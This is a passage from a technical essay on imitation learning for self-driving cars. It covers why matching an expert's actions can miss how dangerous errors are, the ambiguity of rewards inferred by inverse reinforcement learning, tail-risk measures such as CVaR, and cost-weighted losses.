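Even where the conditions hold, the numbers are discouraging for rare disasters. Suppose that a fatal crash costs 1 and nothing else costs anything, so that $R = 1$. At the 2025 American rate of one death per 91 million miles, about 1.1 trips of ten miles in every 10 million would end in a death. To guarantee with 95% confidence that copying adds no more risk than that, the bound requires

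$$n \ge \frac{8 \ln 80}{1.1 \times 10^{-7}} \approx 320 \text{ million trips}$$

and that is for a choice between just two candidate policies. A neural network can represent vastly more. The bound covers the worst case, so a real learner may need far less data, but the theorem alone cannot certify a car as being that safe.

### What each error costs

The bounds need only an error rate or a count of recordings because they charge every error at a worst-case price. An exact formula for the learner's extra cost also exists. Liu and colleagues credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002), and researchers call it the *performance difference lemma*. In terms of cost, it is

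$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^t}\Big[Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s, \pi(s)) - Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s, \pi^*(s))\Big]$$

Here $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of situations at step $t$ when the learner drives. The bracket is the difference in expected cost, from the same situation, between having the learner take one action before the expert takes over and having the expert drive throughout. It is zero wherever the learner and the expert choose the same action.

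Ross and colleagues' proof considers a learner that drives the first few steps and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover one step later has the learner take one action in place of the expert, which changes the expected cost by the bracket for that step. As the handover moves from the very start, where the expert does all the driving, to the very end, where the learner does, these changes add up to the whole difference in expected cost between learner and expert.

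The learner's true extra cost is therefore the sum of its errors, each weighted by the rise in cost-to-go it causes. A matching loss uses other weights, such as 1 for every wrong action or the squared distance from the label. The DAgger bound replaces every nonzero bracket with the worst case, $u$. Foster and colleagues likewise assign a cost of up to $R$ to any drive that contains a difference, however trivial. Both steps are valid, but they discard the differences in weight that distinguish a clumsy driver from a lethal one.

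Suppose a drive has 1,000 decisions. A fatal crash carries a penalty of 1 and ends the drive, while tapping the brakes needlessly carries a penalty of 0.0001. Pulling out in front of traffic leads to a fatal crash one time in 20.

| | Learner A | Learner B | Learner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | Brakes slightly early | Pulls out in front of traffic | Brakes slightly early |
| Errors per drive | 1 | 1 | 50 |
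| Rise in cost-to-go per error | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| True extra cost per drive | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Bound $uT\varepsilon$, with $u = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 50 |

A and B have the same error rate, but B does 500 times as much harm as A. C makes 50 times as many errors as B but does a tenth of the harm. The bound gives A and B the same value and C by far the worst one. The bound is also of no practical use for any of the three, since the harm from one drive can hardly exceed 1.

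A policy with low loss can still be dangerous, but the possible harm shrinks as its error rate falls. Extra cost cannot exceed $u$ times the expected number of errors, so a thousandfold cut in errors on the learner's own drives also cuts the worst case a thousandfold. Squared error also helps somewhat, because it penalises large departures from the expert more than small ones, and large departures are often more dangerous. But neither point is enough to determine how low the loss must be for a particular policy to be safe, because that depends on how much cost its remaining errors add, which the loss does not measure.

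### Three causes of the same crash

When a cloned policy crashes, the cause could be loss symmetry, covariate shift, or an expert who could see more than the learner. Each can occur without the other two, though people often confuse them.

Loss symmetry can arise in a single decision. In the earlier example of swerving onto the shoulder or into oncoming traffic, the situation was familiar and nothing was hidden, but the two swerves had the same loss even though one was more dangerous. In Kääriäinen's sequence, every mistake is equally bad, so the loss misses no difference between them, and the learner has all the information it needs. Its mistakes multiply only because it builds on its own output. The parked vans example also involves a single decision, with no drift into unfamiliar situations. The only actions are braking and carrying on, so each case has just one wrong action, and there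 is no other wrong action for the loss to score the same. The learner fails because it cannot see the pedestrian.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Perturbing the training data is a common way to teach a policy to cope with situations slightly off the expert's path, but it would not help with the pedestrian behind the van. *CW-ERM* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained a planner on 180 hours of urban driving, with and without such perturbations. In closed-loop simulation of recorded test scenes, the perturbations cut front collisions from 67 to 14 and side collisions from 97 to 55. Both versions used ordinary behaviour cloning with no term for collisions, so most of the front collisions were avoidable without changing how the loss weighted errors. This suggests that covariate shift was their main cause.

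Wang and Yang show that covariate shift, a change in the mix of situations, can raise or lower a fixed policy's average imitation error, depending on whether the policy now meets more of the situations it handles badly or more of those it handles well. They also warn against using raw log loss to measure this change, because it includes the unpredictability of the expert's own choices. In one calculated example, a new mix of situations widened the gap between the policy and the expert by 0.042 on the logarithmic scale, but the log loss fell by 0.065 because the expert's choices had become easier to predict.

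### Does closeness to the expert predict good driving?

The theory does not settle whether low-loss policies drive badly in practice. Several groups have studied this by comparing open-loop error, the distance from the expert on recorded drives, with closed-loop performance.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA driving simulator, with the expert supplying the throttle and brake. They compared each network's steering error with the share of navigation trials it completed in a town and weather absent from its training. The strength of the correlation was only 0.39 for squared error and 0.61 for absolute error, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They had first discarded the half of the models with the worst open-loop scores, which tends to weaken a correlation,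 so 0.39 may understate how informative squared error is across the full set of models.

Two of their networks had similar prediction accuracy, but one crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trials. The first network made a large but brief steering error in a turn, which barely affected its average error. The two networks are a real-world counterpart to learners A and B, though they also differed in their training loss and in the number of cameras used to collect their training data.

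Codevilla and colleagues then measured the same squared error on images that included views from two side-facing cameras, which resemble what a car sees when it has turned away from the expert's path. The correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.77. The error formula had not changed, so much of the original weakness came from testing the networks only on the expert's path, not from the symmetry of squared error.

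A larger test used nuPlan, which combines 1,300 hours of real driving data with a simulator. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat all the leading learned planners in closed-loop tests. The learned planners were better at forecasting the human driver's path. However, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, points out that the simulated traffic follows rules similar to those of the old planner, which may have given that planner an unfair advantage.

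Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 versions of a more modern planner on 36 longer CARLA routes. They measured driving quality with CARLA's Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. Two error measures that had correlated at about 0.65 with success in the 2018 study correlated at only 0.22 and 0.56 with Driving Score. The best existing measure reached about 0.61. Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors where the network's own predictions were unstable. They attribute the gap between prediction error and driving performance partly to loss symmetry, partly to the scarcity of dangerous events in recordings, and partly to small errors that build up.

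Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the newest comparison, in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, using published results instead of training new models. Across seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the expert and Driving Score, where −1 would mean that planners closer to the expert always score higher. The figures in their table, however, give about −0.14. With only seven planners, neither value differs reliably from zero. The planner closest to the expert had the second-worst Driving Score, although the one furthest from the expert had the worst. They also cite an earlier finding that a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best open-loop results on a popular set of recordings.

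Scores that measure consequences predicted closed-loop driving much better. Across eight planners, the overall NAVSIM score, which covers collisions, staying on the road and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop Driving Score. This kind of score was less reliable in Aich and colleagues' tests, where it predicted closed-loop driving less well than the team's uncertainty-weighted error did.

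These studies also measure driving quality, which is not quite the same as safety. In the comparison of seven planners, hitting another vehicle multiplied a route's score by 0.60, and driving too slowly multiplied it by 0.70. Among the eight planners, closed-loop performance had a correlation of 0.83 with the NAVSIM score for progress but 0.45 with the score for avoiding collisions. All eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so that score varied too little to predict much.

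A weak correlation also doesn't show which problem caused it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists reasons for disagreement that are unrelated to how serious an error is, such as the details of the controller that turns a planned path into steering. It also notes that open-loop scores often penalise good alternatives to the expert's choice. A planner can therefore have a high error and still drive well.

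There is also some evidence that closer copying goes with fewer failures. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo, the robotaxi company, on planners that share one type of network design. As the data and computing power grew, open-loop loss and the closed-loop failure rate fell together, following a power law. The relationship did not hold across different designs. A falling loss is therefore a reasonable sign that a given design is improving, but loss is a poor way to choose between designs and does not show how dangerous the remaining failures are.

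## What demonstrations leave undetermined about danger

Demonstrations often contain no information about the dangers that a matching loss misses. An expert label does not rank the actions the expert did not take. One of these may be slightly worse than the expert's choice and another may be fatal, but the data does not show how bad either would be.

### Two roads with the same recordings

In the earlier case, a car in front stops suddenly. Suppose the recordings don't show which of two roads the expert is on. Road 1 has a firm shoulder and heavy oncoming traffic. Road 2 has a shoulder that ends in a sheer drop, and its opposite lane is closed to traffic.

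| | Cost on road 1 | Cost on road 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake (the expert label) | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve onto the shoulder | 1 | 100 |
| Swerve into the opposite lane | 100 | 1 |

The expert brakes on both roads. The recordings are therefore identical, and any method that learns from them alone produces the same policy for both. Say this policy brakes with probability $1-p$, takes the shoulder with probability $q$ and takes the opposite lane with probability $p-q$. Its expected costs are

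$$C_1 = q + 100(p-q), \qquad C_2 = 100q + (p-q), \qquad C_1 + C_2 = 101p$$

At least one of the two expected costs must be $50.5p$ or more. If the policy fails to brake one time in ten ($p = 0.1$), its expected cost is at least 5.05 on one of the roads. A policy that failed just as often but was given the costs would always swerve the harmless way, at an expected cost of 0.1. A different loss would not help, and more recordings help only if they reduce $p$.

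The missing comparison has to come from another source, such as a recording of a driver who could not stop in time and chose to steer onto the shoulder, or recordings of bad driving that someone had labelled unsafe.

### Inferring the reward behind the behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function (a cost with the sign reversed) that would explain the expert's actions, then computes a policy from it. If the inference worked, the learner could tell how bad an action is even if the expert never took it in the demonstrations.

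Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are compatible with an expert who always acts optimally. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for a finite number of situations. Call the expert's action $a_1$ in every situation, let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one under action $a$, and let $R$ list the reward of each situation. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expert is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

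$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the value of each situation, which is the total future reward from there if the expert carries on as usual. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

The expert's policy is optimal under many different rewards. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal. If the expert never goes to the bottom of a cliff, the reward there can be arbitrarily low, because lowering it only makes the expert's route better by comparison.

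Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed rules of thumb for picking one reward from the set. One is to choose the reward that makes the expert's action better than the next best by the widest margin, with a cap on the size of rewards. Another is to favor rewards that are zero in most situations. Both rules are convenient for computation, but neither adds evidence about harm, so in the example of the two roads, neither would give a reason to treat one swerve as worse than the other.

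### Which ambiguities matter

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a given purpose if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022).

One harmless case is *potential shaping*, which assigns each situation $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trip the additions cancel, except for $-\Phi$ at the starting point, which is the same for every policy. The original and modified rewards therefore rank all policies the same way, even though they look quite different.

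An optimal expert's behaviour leaves a more serious ambiguity. If the expert sometimes takes each optimal action, its behaviour determines which policies are optimal in that environment. A learner that could compute and carry out one of those policies would need nothing more, but real learners make mistakes, so they also need to know how the other policies rank. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the expert's behaviour does not determine this ranking, except in special cases.

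#### What an expert's mistakes reveal

An expert who sometimes errs gives away more. A common model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that an action's probability falls exponentially with its extra cost over the best action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{-\beta \times \text{extra cost}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable expert. Mistakes then reveal how bad each action is, because the worse ones are rarer. With unlimited data from such an expert, every compatible reward ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the expert acted.

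The need for unlimited data is hard to meet when the mistakes are catastrophic. Let $\beta = 1$ and let the shoulder have an extra cost of 1. If swerving into oncoming traffic has an extra cost of 20, the expert does it about once in 660 million such scenes. If the extra cost is 100, the expert effectively never does it. No realistic set of recordings could distinguish these two costs, so the recordings give the least information about the most dangerous actions.

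The model of the expert also has to be right. Skalse and Abate show that the inferred ranking is robust to a wrong value of $\beta$ but to no other departure from the Boltzmann model. If the method instead assumes a perfectly optimal expert, the ranking is not robust to any departure, and people fit neither model exactly.

#### A certain scratch or a rare crash

Skalse and colleagues show that even a Boltzmann-rational expert behaves the same way if reward is moved between an action's possible outcomes, as long as the expected reward is unchanged. The resulting ambiguity about the reward matters a great deal for safety. Suppose that overtaking before a blind bend leads to a head-on meeting one time in 1,000. The expert's behaviour is equally consistent with a penalty of 1 for each head-on meeting and a penalty of 0.001 for every such overtake, regardless of the outcome.

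Suppose the learner moves to a busier road, where one attempt in ten meets an oncoming car. Overtaking now has an expected penalty of 0.1 under the first reward, but still only 0.001 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that if the environment responds to actions at all differently, some compatible reward will give the wrong optimal policies. Changing the discount factor has a similar effect in all but trivial environments. The result about changed environments requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, as a penalty for crashing does.

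Assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the expert, the position is as follows.

| Use of the inferred reward | Optimal expert | Boltzmann-rational expert |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an optimal policy in the same environment | Enough | Enough |
| Ranking flawed policies by average cost in the same environment | Not enough | Enough |
| Finding an optimal policy after the environment changes | Not enough | Not enough |
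| Comparing rare worst outcomes | Not enough | Not enough |

Watching the expert in more than one environment can help. If the driver overtakes just as readily on the busier road, the reward probably treats overtaking as a fixed nuisance, and if the driver stops overtaking there, the reward depends on the oncoming cars. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch analyse this problem in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for experts who act with a standard form of randomness. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations from as few as two environments can resolve the ambiguity for such experts, if the environments respond differently enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that adding suboptimal demonstrators also steadily shrinks the set of compatible rewards.

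### Measuring the worst outcomes

The scratch and the crash have the same average cost, so telling them apart takes a measure of the *tail*, the rare and costly end of a risk profile. Finance supplies two. Let $Z$ be the total cost of a trip and $\alpha$ a confidence level such as 0.99. The *value at risk* is the smallest cost that the trip stays within with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

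The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst $1-\alpha$ of trips. A formula that works for any distribution is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

In the earlier example, pulling onto the verge and overtaking before the bend both have an average cost of 0.001. At the 99% level, the value at risk is 0.001 for the verge and 0 for overtaking, because 999 overtakes in 1,000 have no cost. Overtaking therefore rates as safer by this measure, even though it can be fatal. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) object to value at risk because it ignores outcomes beyond the threshold.

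CVaR ranks the two policies correctly. The minimum for overtaking is at $\nu = 0$, which gives a CVaR of $0.001/0.01 = 0.1$, a hundred times the verge's 0.001. At the 99.9% level, the CVaR of overtaking rises to 1, the full cost of the crash, while the verge's stays at 0.001.

Brown and colleagues apply CVaR to the ambiguity in the reward itself. Their method draws many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations and searches for a policy that does well both on average and under the worst few. In one of their examples, a car meets an unfamiliar object in the road. Suppose there are 20 equally likely reward functions, and the object is harmless under 19 of them. Driving over it carries a penalty of 0 under those 19 and 100 under the other, an average of 5, while slowing down carries a penalty of 6 under all of them. A policy that minimizes only the average penalty drives over the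 object. The CVaR at the 95% level is 100 for driving over it and 6 for slowing down, so a policy that gives CVaR enough weight slows down.

The objective keeps the average because a car that considered only unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy highway. But the method can guard only against dangers represented in the candidate rewards, and the demonstrations may provide little evidence about how probable each one is.

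### Learners that match the expert's average

A learner can perform about as well as its expert on average and still have worse outcomes in its worst runs. Much of the evidence comes from *generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, in which a classifier learns to tell the learner's situations and actions from the expert's while the learner's policy learns to make them indistinguishable. If the policy succeeds, each combination of situation and action occurs as often for the learner as for the expert. Average total reward depends only on those frequencies, so it is then the same for both under any reward function.

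The frequencies do not show how dangerous events combine within a trip. Suppose an expert overtakes exactly once per trip, on one of two stretches of road that she picks at random. A learner with no memory that copies her frequencies overtakes on each stretch with probability one half. It also averages one overtaking manoeuvre per trip, but it overtakes twice on a quarter of its trips.

In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) compared GAIL's worst runs with the expert's on five simulated tasks, most of which involved controlling a walking or running body. They ran each policy 50 times and took the CVaR at the 90% level, which is the average of roughly the worst five runs. By this measure, GAIL did worse than the expert on four of the five tasks. On the arm-reaching task, where lower scores are better, GAIL's worst runs averaged 13.25 and the expert's 6.34. With a simulated humanoid,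 where higher scores are better, GAIL's worst runs averaged 1,299 and the expert's 4,591. GAIL did better than the expert only with a two-legged walker.

Risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL) adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective to reduce tail risk. It improved on GAIL's tail in all five tasks, lowering the arm's tail cost to 9.41 and raising the humanoid's tail score to 4,640. The learner isn't given the true costs, so the added term uses a substitute derived from the classifier, and RAIL therefore penalises runs that look very unlike the expert's. This evidently helped with the true costs in these tasks, but it may not help when a run looks normal until it crashes.

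Five bad runs per policy is a small sample. The tables in *RAIL* also report only tails, so some of GAIL's shortfall may come from worse performance overall. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the same GAIL code and did not see such poor tails. They added noise to their own tasks because, they point out, the simulated bodies respond in a fixed way to each action, which leaves the policy as the only source of randomness. Their method compares the learner's tail with the expert's tail. By their analysis, RAIL compares the learner's tail with the expert's average, so it does not account for how much risk the expert accepts.

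The scores below are for the pole task, and higher scores are better. They are averages over the ten best policies from late in training, which Lacotte and colleagues picked separately for each column.

| | Average score | Average of the worst 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 333 | 294 |
| GAIL | 326 | 258 |
| RAIL | 319 | 229 |
| Risk-sensitive GAIL | 325 | 278 |

GAIL was 2% below the expert on average but 12% below in the tail. Risk-sensitive GAIL had nearly the same average and closed more than half of the gap in the tail. RAIL did worse than plain GAIL here, though its tail score varied widely between training runs. Without selection of the best policies, GAIL's average fell to 296, 11% below the expert, and its tail score fell to 109, 63% below.

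Lacotte and colleagues also prove that such gaps can be large in principle. If the learner's frequencies are within a distance $\delta$ of the expert's, the difference in CVaR over the worst fraction $f$ of runs can still be $\delta/f$ or more. For the worst 1% of runs, the difference can therefore be at least 100 times $\delta$.

Behaviour cloning can reproduce the tail of an expert's distribution of total reward if it has enough data and all the information that the expert acts on. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measured the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions in 50 small random environments. When the expert's choices depended on earlier events, ordinary cloning without memory improved from 0.099 with 20 recordings to 0.072 with 300, but only to 0.068 with 10,000. A version that also received the running total of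 reward reached 0.005, but it needs to know the reward. When the expert acted only on the current situation, ordinary cloning reached 0.003 and slightly outperformed the more elaborate version.

Matching the expert's tail risk is enough only if that risk is acceptable where the learner will operate. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) addresses demonstrations given under easier conditions. It adds a penalty whenever copying the expert would break a CVaR limit, but engineers have to supply the safety requirement because the demonstrations do not contain it.

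### Reading danger from an expert's care

Demonstrations may contain more information about danger than the choice of route suggests. People slow down near a school and grip a ladder more tightly near the top, and this extra care takes time and effort. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) proposes using this care to distinguish a catastrophe from a nuisance.

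In a small game built on a four-by-six grid, a cliff runs along one edge and the goal is at the end of the cliff. Falling off ends the game with a very large penalty. Each move may go in a random direction, and the player can reduce that chance by accepting a penalty for taking more care. At care level $c$, the move goes as intended with probability $1 - 2^{-c}$, and the penalty for care rises in proportion to $c$.

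A simplified version of one move beside the cliff shows why care is informative. Let each level of care cost $k$, let a fraction $q$ of slips go over the edge, and let a fall cost $K$. The expected cost of the move is

$$kc + qK\,2^{-c}$$

Each extra level costs $k$ and halves the chance of a slip. If the expert settles on level $c$, the last level must have been worth its price and the next one must not be, which gives

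$$\frac{k\,2^{c}}{q} \le K \le \frac{k\,2^{c+1}}{q}$$

With $k = 1$ and $q = 1/4$, an expert's choice of level 3 implies that the loss from a fall is between 32 and 64, while a choice of level 10 implies a loss between 4,096 and 8,192. An expert who could not choose a level of care might keep away from the edge whether the loss was in the lower or the higher range, and leave identical recordings.

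Hanslope and Aitchison first tested a standard method without care levels on 10,000 games by a simulated expert that chose worse moves less often, much as in the Boltzmann model. The method located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling, although in theory it would find the true reward with unlimited data. With 14 care levels, 100 games by an optimal computer player were enough to recover how severe a fall was. Ten games by a human player, who held a key down longer to take more care, were also enough to show this, though the inferred rewards varied considerably.

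The result is promising, but the test was very small. The human player was one of the paper's two authors, who knew the game well. The baseline also differed in more than the care signal, since it used a different inference method and a version of the game where every move went as intended. For the computer player's games, the algorithm favoured wide margins between actions and capped rewards at 1,000, so the cap helped set the scale of the inferred penalty.

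The inference assumes that the expert knows about the danger and judges it correctly, and that the learner knows what the expert gives up by taking care and how much protection that care provides. The formula gives only the product $qK$, so the same level of care could mean a likely bruise or an unlikely death, unless the learner knows how often slips lead to falls. A timid expert would make every hazard look worse than it is. If the expert already uses the highest level of care, the formula gives only a lower limit on the penalty.

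In the game, the player sets the care level explicitly. A driving log records speed rather than care, and a driver may slow down because of traffic, a passenger's comfort or an unfamiliar road. Hanslope and Aitchison leave the problem of inferring care from such behaviour to future work. A lack of care can also mislead a learner. The driver who could see over the parked vans slowed down only for a visible pedestrian. If a learner with a lower camera took the driver's speed as a sign of low danger, it would conclude that it could also pass the vans safely at speed.

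## Putting the cost of errors into the loss

Demonstrations may not show how bad an error would be, but engineers often have some idea. They know, for instance, that stopping too late is usually worse than stopping too early. The oldest way to use this knowledge is to keep the expert's labels and give worse errors more weight in the loss.

The method comes from economic forecasting. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (2001, first published in 1969), Granger pointed out that real costs in economics and management are unlikely to follow squared error and often depend on whether the forecast is too high or too low. He suggested adding a constant to the forecast to allow for this.

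### How far to lean away from the costly side

Suppose a planner predicts where the expert would stop behind another car. Let $x$ be the predicted stopping point and $y$ the actual one. The penalty is $c_{\text{under}}$ per metre if $x$ falls short of $y$ and $c_{\text{over}}$ per metre if $x$ goes past it.

Moving the prediction forward by a tiny distance adds $c_{\text{over}}$ per metre if the expert stops before $x$, and saves $c_{\text{under}}$ per metre if the expert stops beyond it. At the best prediction the two balance:

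$$c_{\text{over}}\,P(y \le x) = c_{\text{under}}\,P(y > x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(y \le x) = \frac{c_{\text{under}}}{c_{\text{under}} + c_{\text{over}}}$$

The best prediction is a *quantile*, the point that the outcome stays below with a given probability. If the loss penalizes overshooting and undershooting equally, that quantile is the median, so the planner in the earlier braking example kept going until the chance that the expert would stop exceeded one half. If the loss penalizes overshooting four times as much, the threshold falls to 0.2, the value that Wang, Li and colleagues used in *Beyond Planning*.

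If overshooting is penalized 99 times as heavily as stopping short, the best target has a 1/100 probability of overshooting. When the expert's stopping place follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m, that target is 2.33 m short of the mean. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) gives formulas for the expected penalty. If stopping one metre short has a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 2.7 for this target and 39.9 for the mean. But the target's expected squared error is 6.4, compared with 1 for the mean, so under an ordinary matching loss it would score as a much worse copy of the expert.

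Linear costs charge the same for the tenth metre of overshoot as for the first. Varian proposed a loss that rises faster in a 1975 paper on real-estate assessment. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, writes this "LINEX" loss as

$$L(D) = b\left(e^{aD} - aD - 1\right), \qquad D = x - y$$

where $b > 0$ sets the scale and a positive $a$ makes overshooting worse. With $a = b = 1$, going 3 m too far costs 16.1 and stopping 3 m short costs 2.05. For errors of 0.1 m the two costs are 0.0052 and 0.0048, because the loss is close to squared error when $aD$ is small.

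To find the best prediction, write the expected loss in terms of $x$ and the mean outcome $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = b\left(e^{ax}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-ay}] - a(x - \mu) - 1\right)$$

The slope is zero when $e^{ax}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{-ay}] = 1$. For a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation $\mathbb{E}[e^{-ay}]$ equals $e^{-a\mu + a^2\sigma^2/2}$, which gives

$$x = \mu - \frac{a\sigma^2}{2}$$

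With $a = 2$, the planner aims 1 m short when the standard deviation is 1 m and 1 cm short when it is 0.1 m.

Under both losses, the correction disappears when there is no uncertainty. A planner that could predict exactly where the expert would stop would stop there too, however asymmetric its loss.

A constant margin therefore works badly when uncertainty varies from scene to scene. Christoffersen and Diebold show that when uncertainty is low, a margin that suits average conditions can be worse than none. In a clear scene where the standard deviation is only 5 cm, the ideal margin is 12 cm, with an expected loss of 0.13. The expected loss is 1.99 with no margin and 2.33 with the 2.33 m margin from the example above.

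### Costs for separate actions

A learner that chooses among separate actions needs a cost for each kind of mistake. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, arranges these in a *cost matrix*, where $C(i,j)$ is the cost of acting as if class $i$ were true when the true class is $j$. The system estimates the probability of each class and picks the $i$ with the lowest expected cost:

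$$\min_i \sum_j P(j \mid s)\, C(i,j)$$

This gives a better answer to the parked-van problem, where one van in 100 hid a pedestrian from the learner. Suppose the costs are as follows.

| | Nobody there | Pedestrian stepping out |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 1 | 1 |
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 |

Carrying on has an expected cost of 10 and slowing down has a cost of 1, so the car slows at every van. The learner had already learned the correct probability, 0.01, by training with cross-entropy, and the improvement comes from how the system uses it. The car would slow for any probability above 0.001.

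The entries in the matrix must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a published German credit dataset that assigns 0 to refusing a bad customer a loan and 1 to refusing a good customer. The bank has the same cash after either refusal, so the two entries should be equal.

Engineers can also apply the costs during training by changing how much each class counts. Under Elkan's formula, a learner that normally acts on whichever class is more probable must count each pedestrian example 999 times as heavily to lower its threshold from 0.5 to 0.001. Elkan advises against this and recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs when making decisions, because reweighting had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree methods then in use. This advice depends on good probability estimates, which are hard to get near 0.001.

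#### Why weights can lose their effect

Modern neural networks give a further reason for caution. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights changed the networks' answers considerably at first. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images that a network classed as dogs had no clear relation to its weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, slightly more than the 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting point. (The first figure comes from majority votes over nine networks, which makes agreement easier.)

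A small model that cannot fit all its data has to make errors somewhere, and the loss weights influence where. A large network can classify every training example correctly, which leaves little training error for the weights to affect. This resembles the forecasting result, where the correction vanished along with the uncertainty. Here, however, the networks in the main experiments still got 15% to 20% of new images wrong, which is worrying because those are the errors that would matter in use.

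Weights help in practice partly because of their effect early in training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without weights eventually leads to the same solution, so the benefit depends on stopping early.

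Other remedies change the training itself. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large network parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but the size of that effect then depended partly on the strength of the penalty. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that weights keep their influence if the loss for confident correct answers falls off more slowly than cross-entropy does. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reviews studies in which weighting affected larger models less than smaller ones.

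These experiments concern classification. Driving data may be harder to fit exactly, because similar scenes often have different labels, so weights should have more influence on a driving policy. But an engineer still can't assume that a weight of 100 makes the finished policy treat an error as 100 times as bad.

### Rare demonstrations and costly ones

Many methods that reweight demonstrations do so because some behaviour is rare. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, divide an expert's behaviour into $k$ kinds, such as heading for a goal and steering round an obstacle. If a fraction $\rho_i$ of the data shows behaviour $i$, the usual behaviour-cloning loss is equivalent to

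$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i \, \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If 95% of the data shows the robot heading for its goal, mistakes in doing so get 19 times the total weight of mistakes in avoiding obstacles. The recordings set this ratio by accident, and it says nothing about the harm that each mistake causes.

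*Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* tested a simple correction in the CARLA simulator. The method weights each example by the inverse of its action's frequency. Training used eight routes recorded in one town. In that town, the weighted policy matched the expert's perfect driving score, while plain cloning averaged 81. The weighted policy also did significantly better than plain cloning in a second town not used in training.

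Weighting by rarity helped here because the important actions, those at traffic lights, happened to be uncommon. But on the route whose weights the paper plots, the greatest weight went to the rarest action, the short burst of acceleration after a light turned green, even though a car that sets off late mostly causes delay, while one that runs a red light can kill someone. Similarly, if a driver brakes for pedestrians in 1% of the recordings and switches on the wipers in 0.1%, inverse-frequency weights make a wiper example count ten times as much as a pedestrian one.

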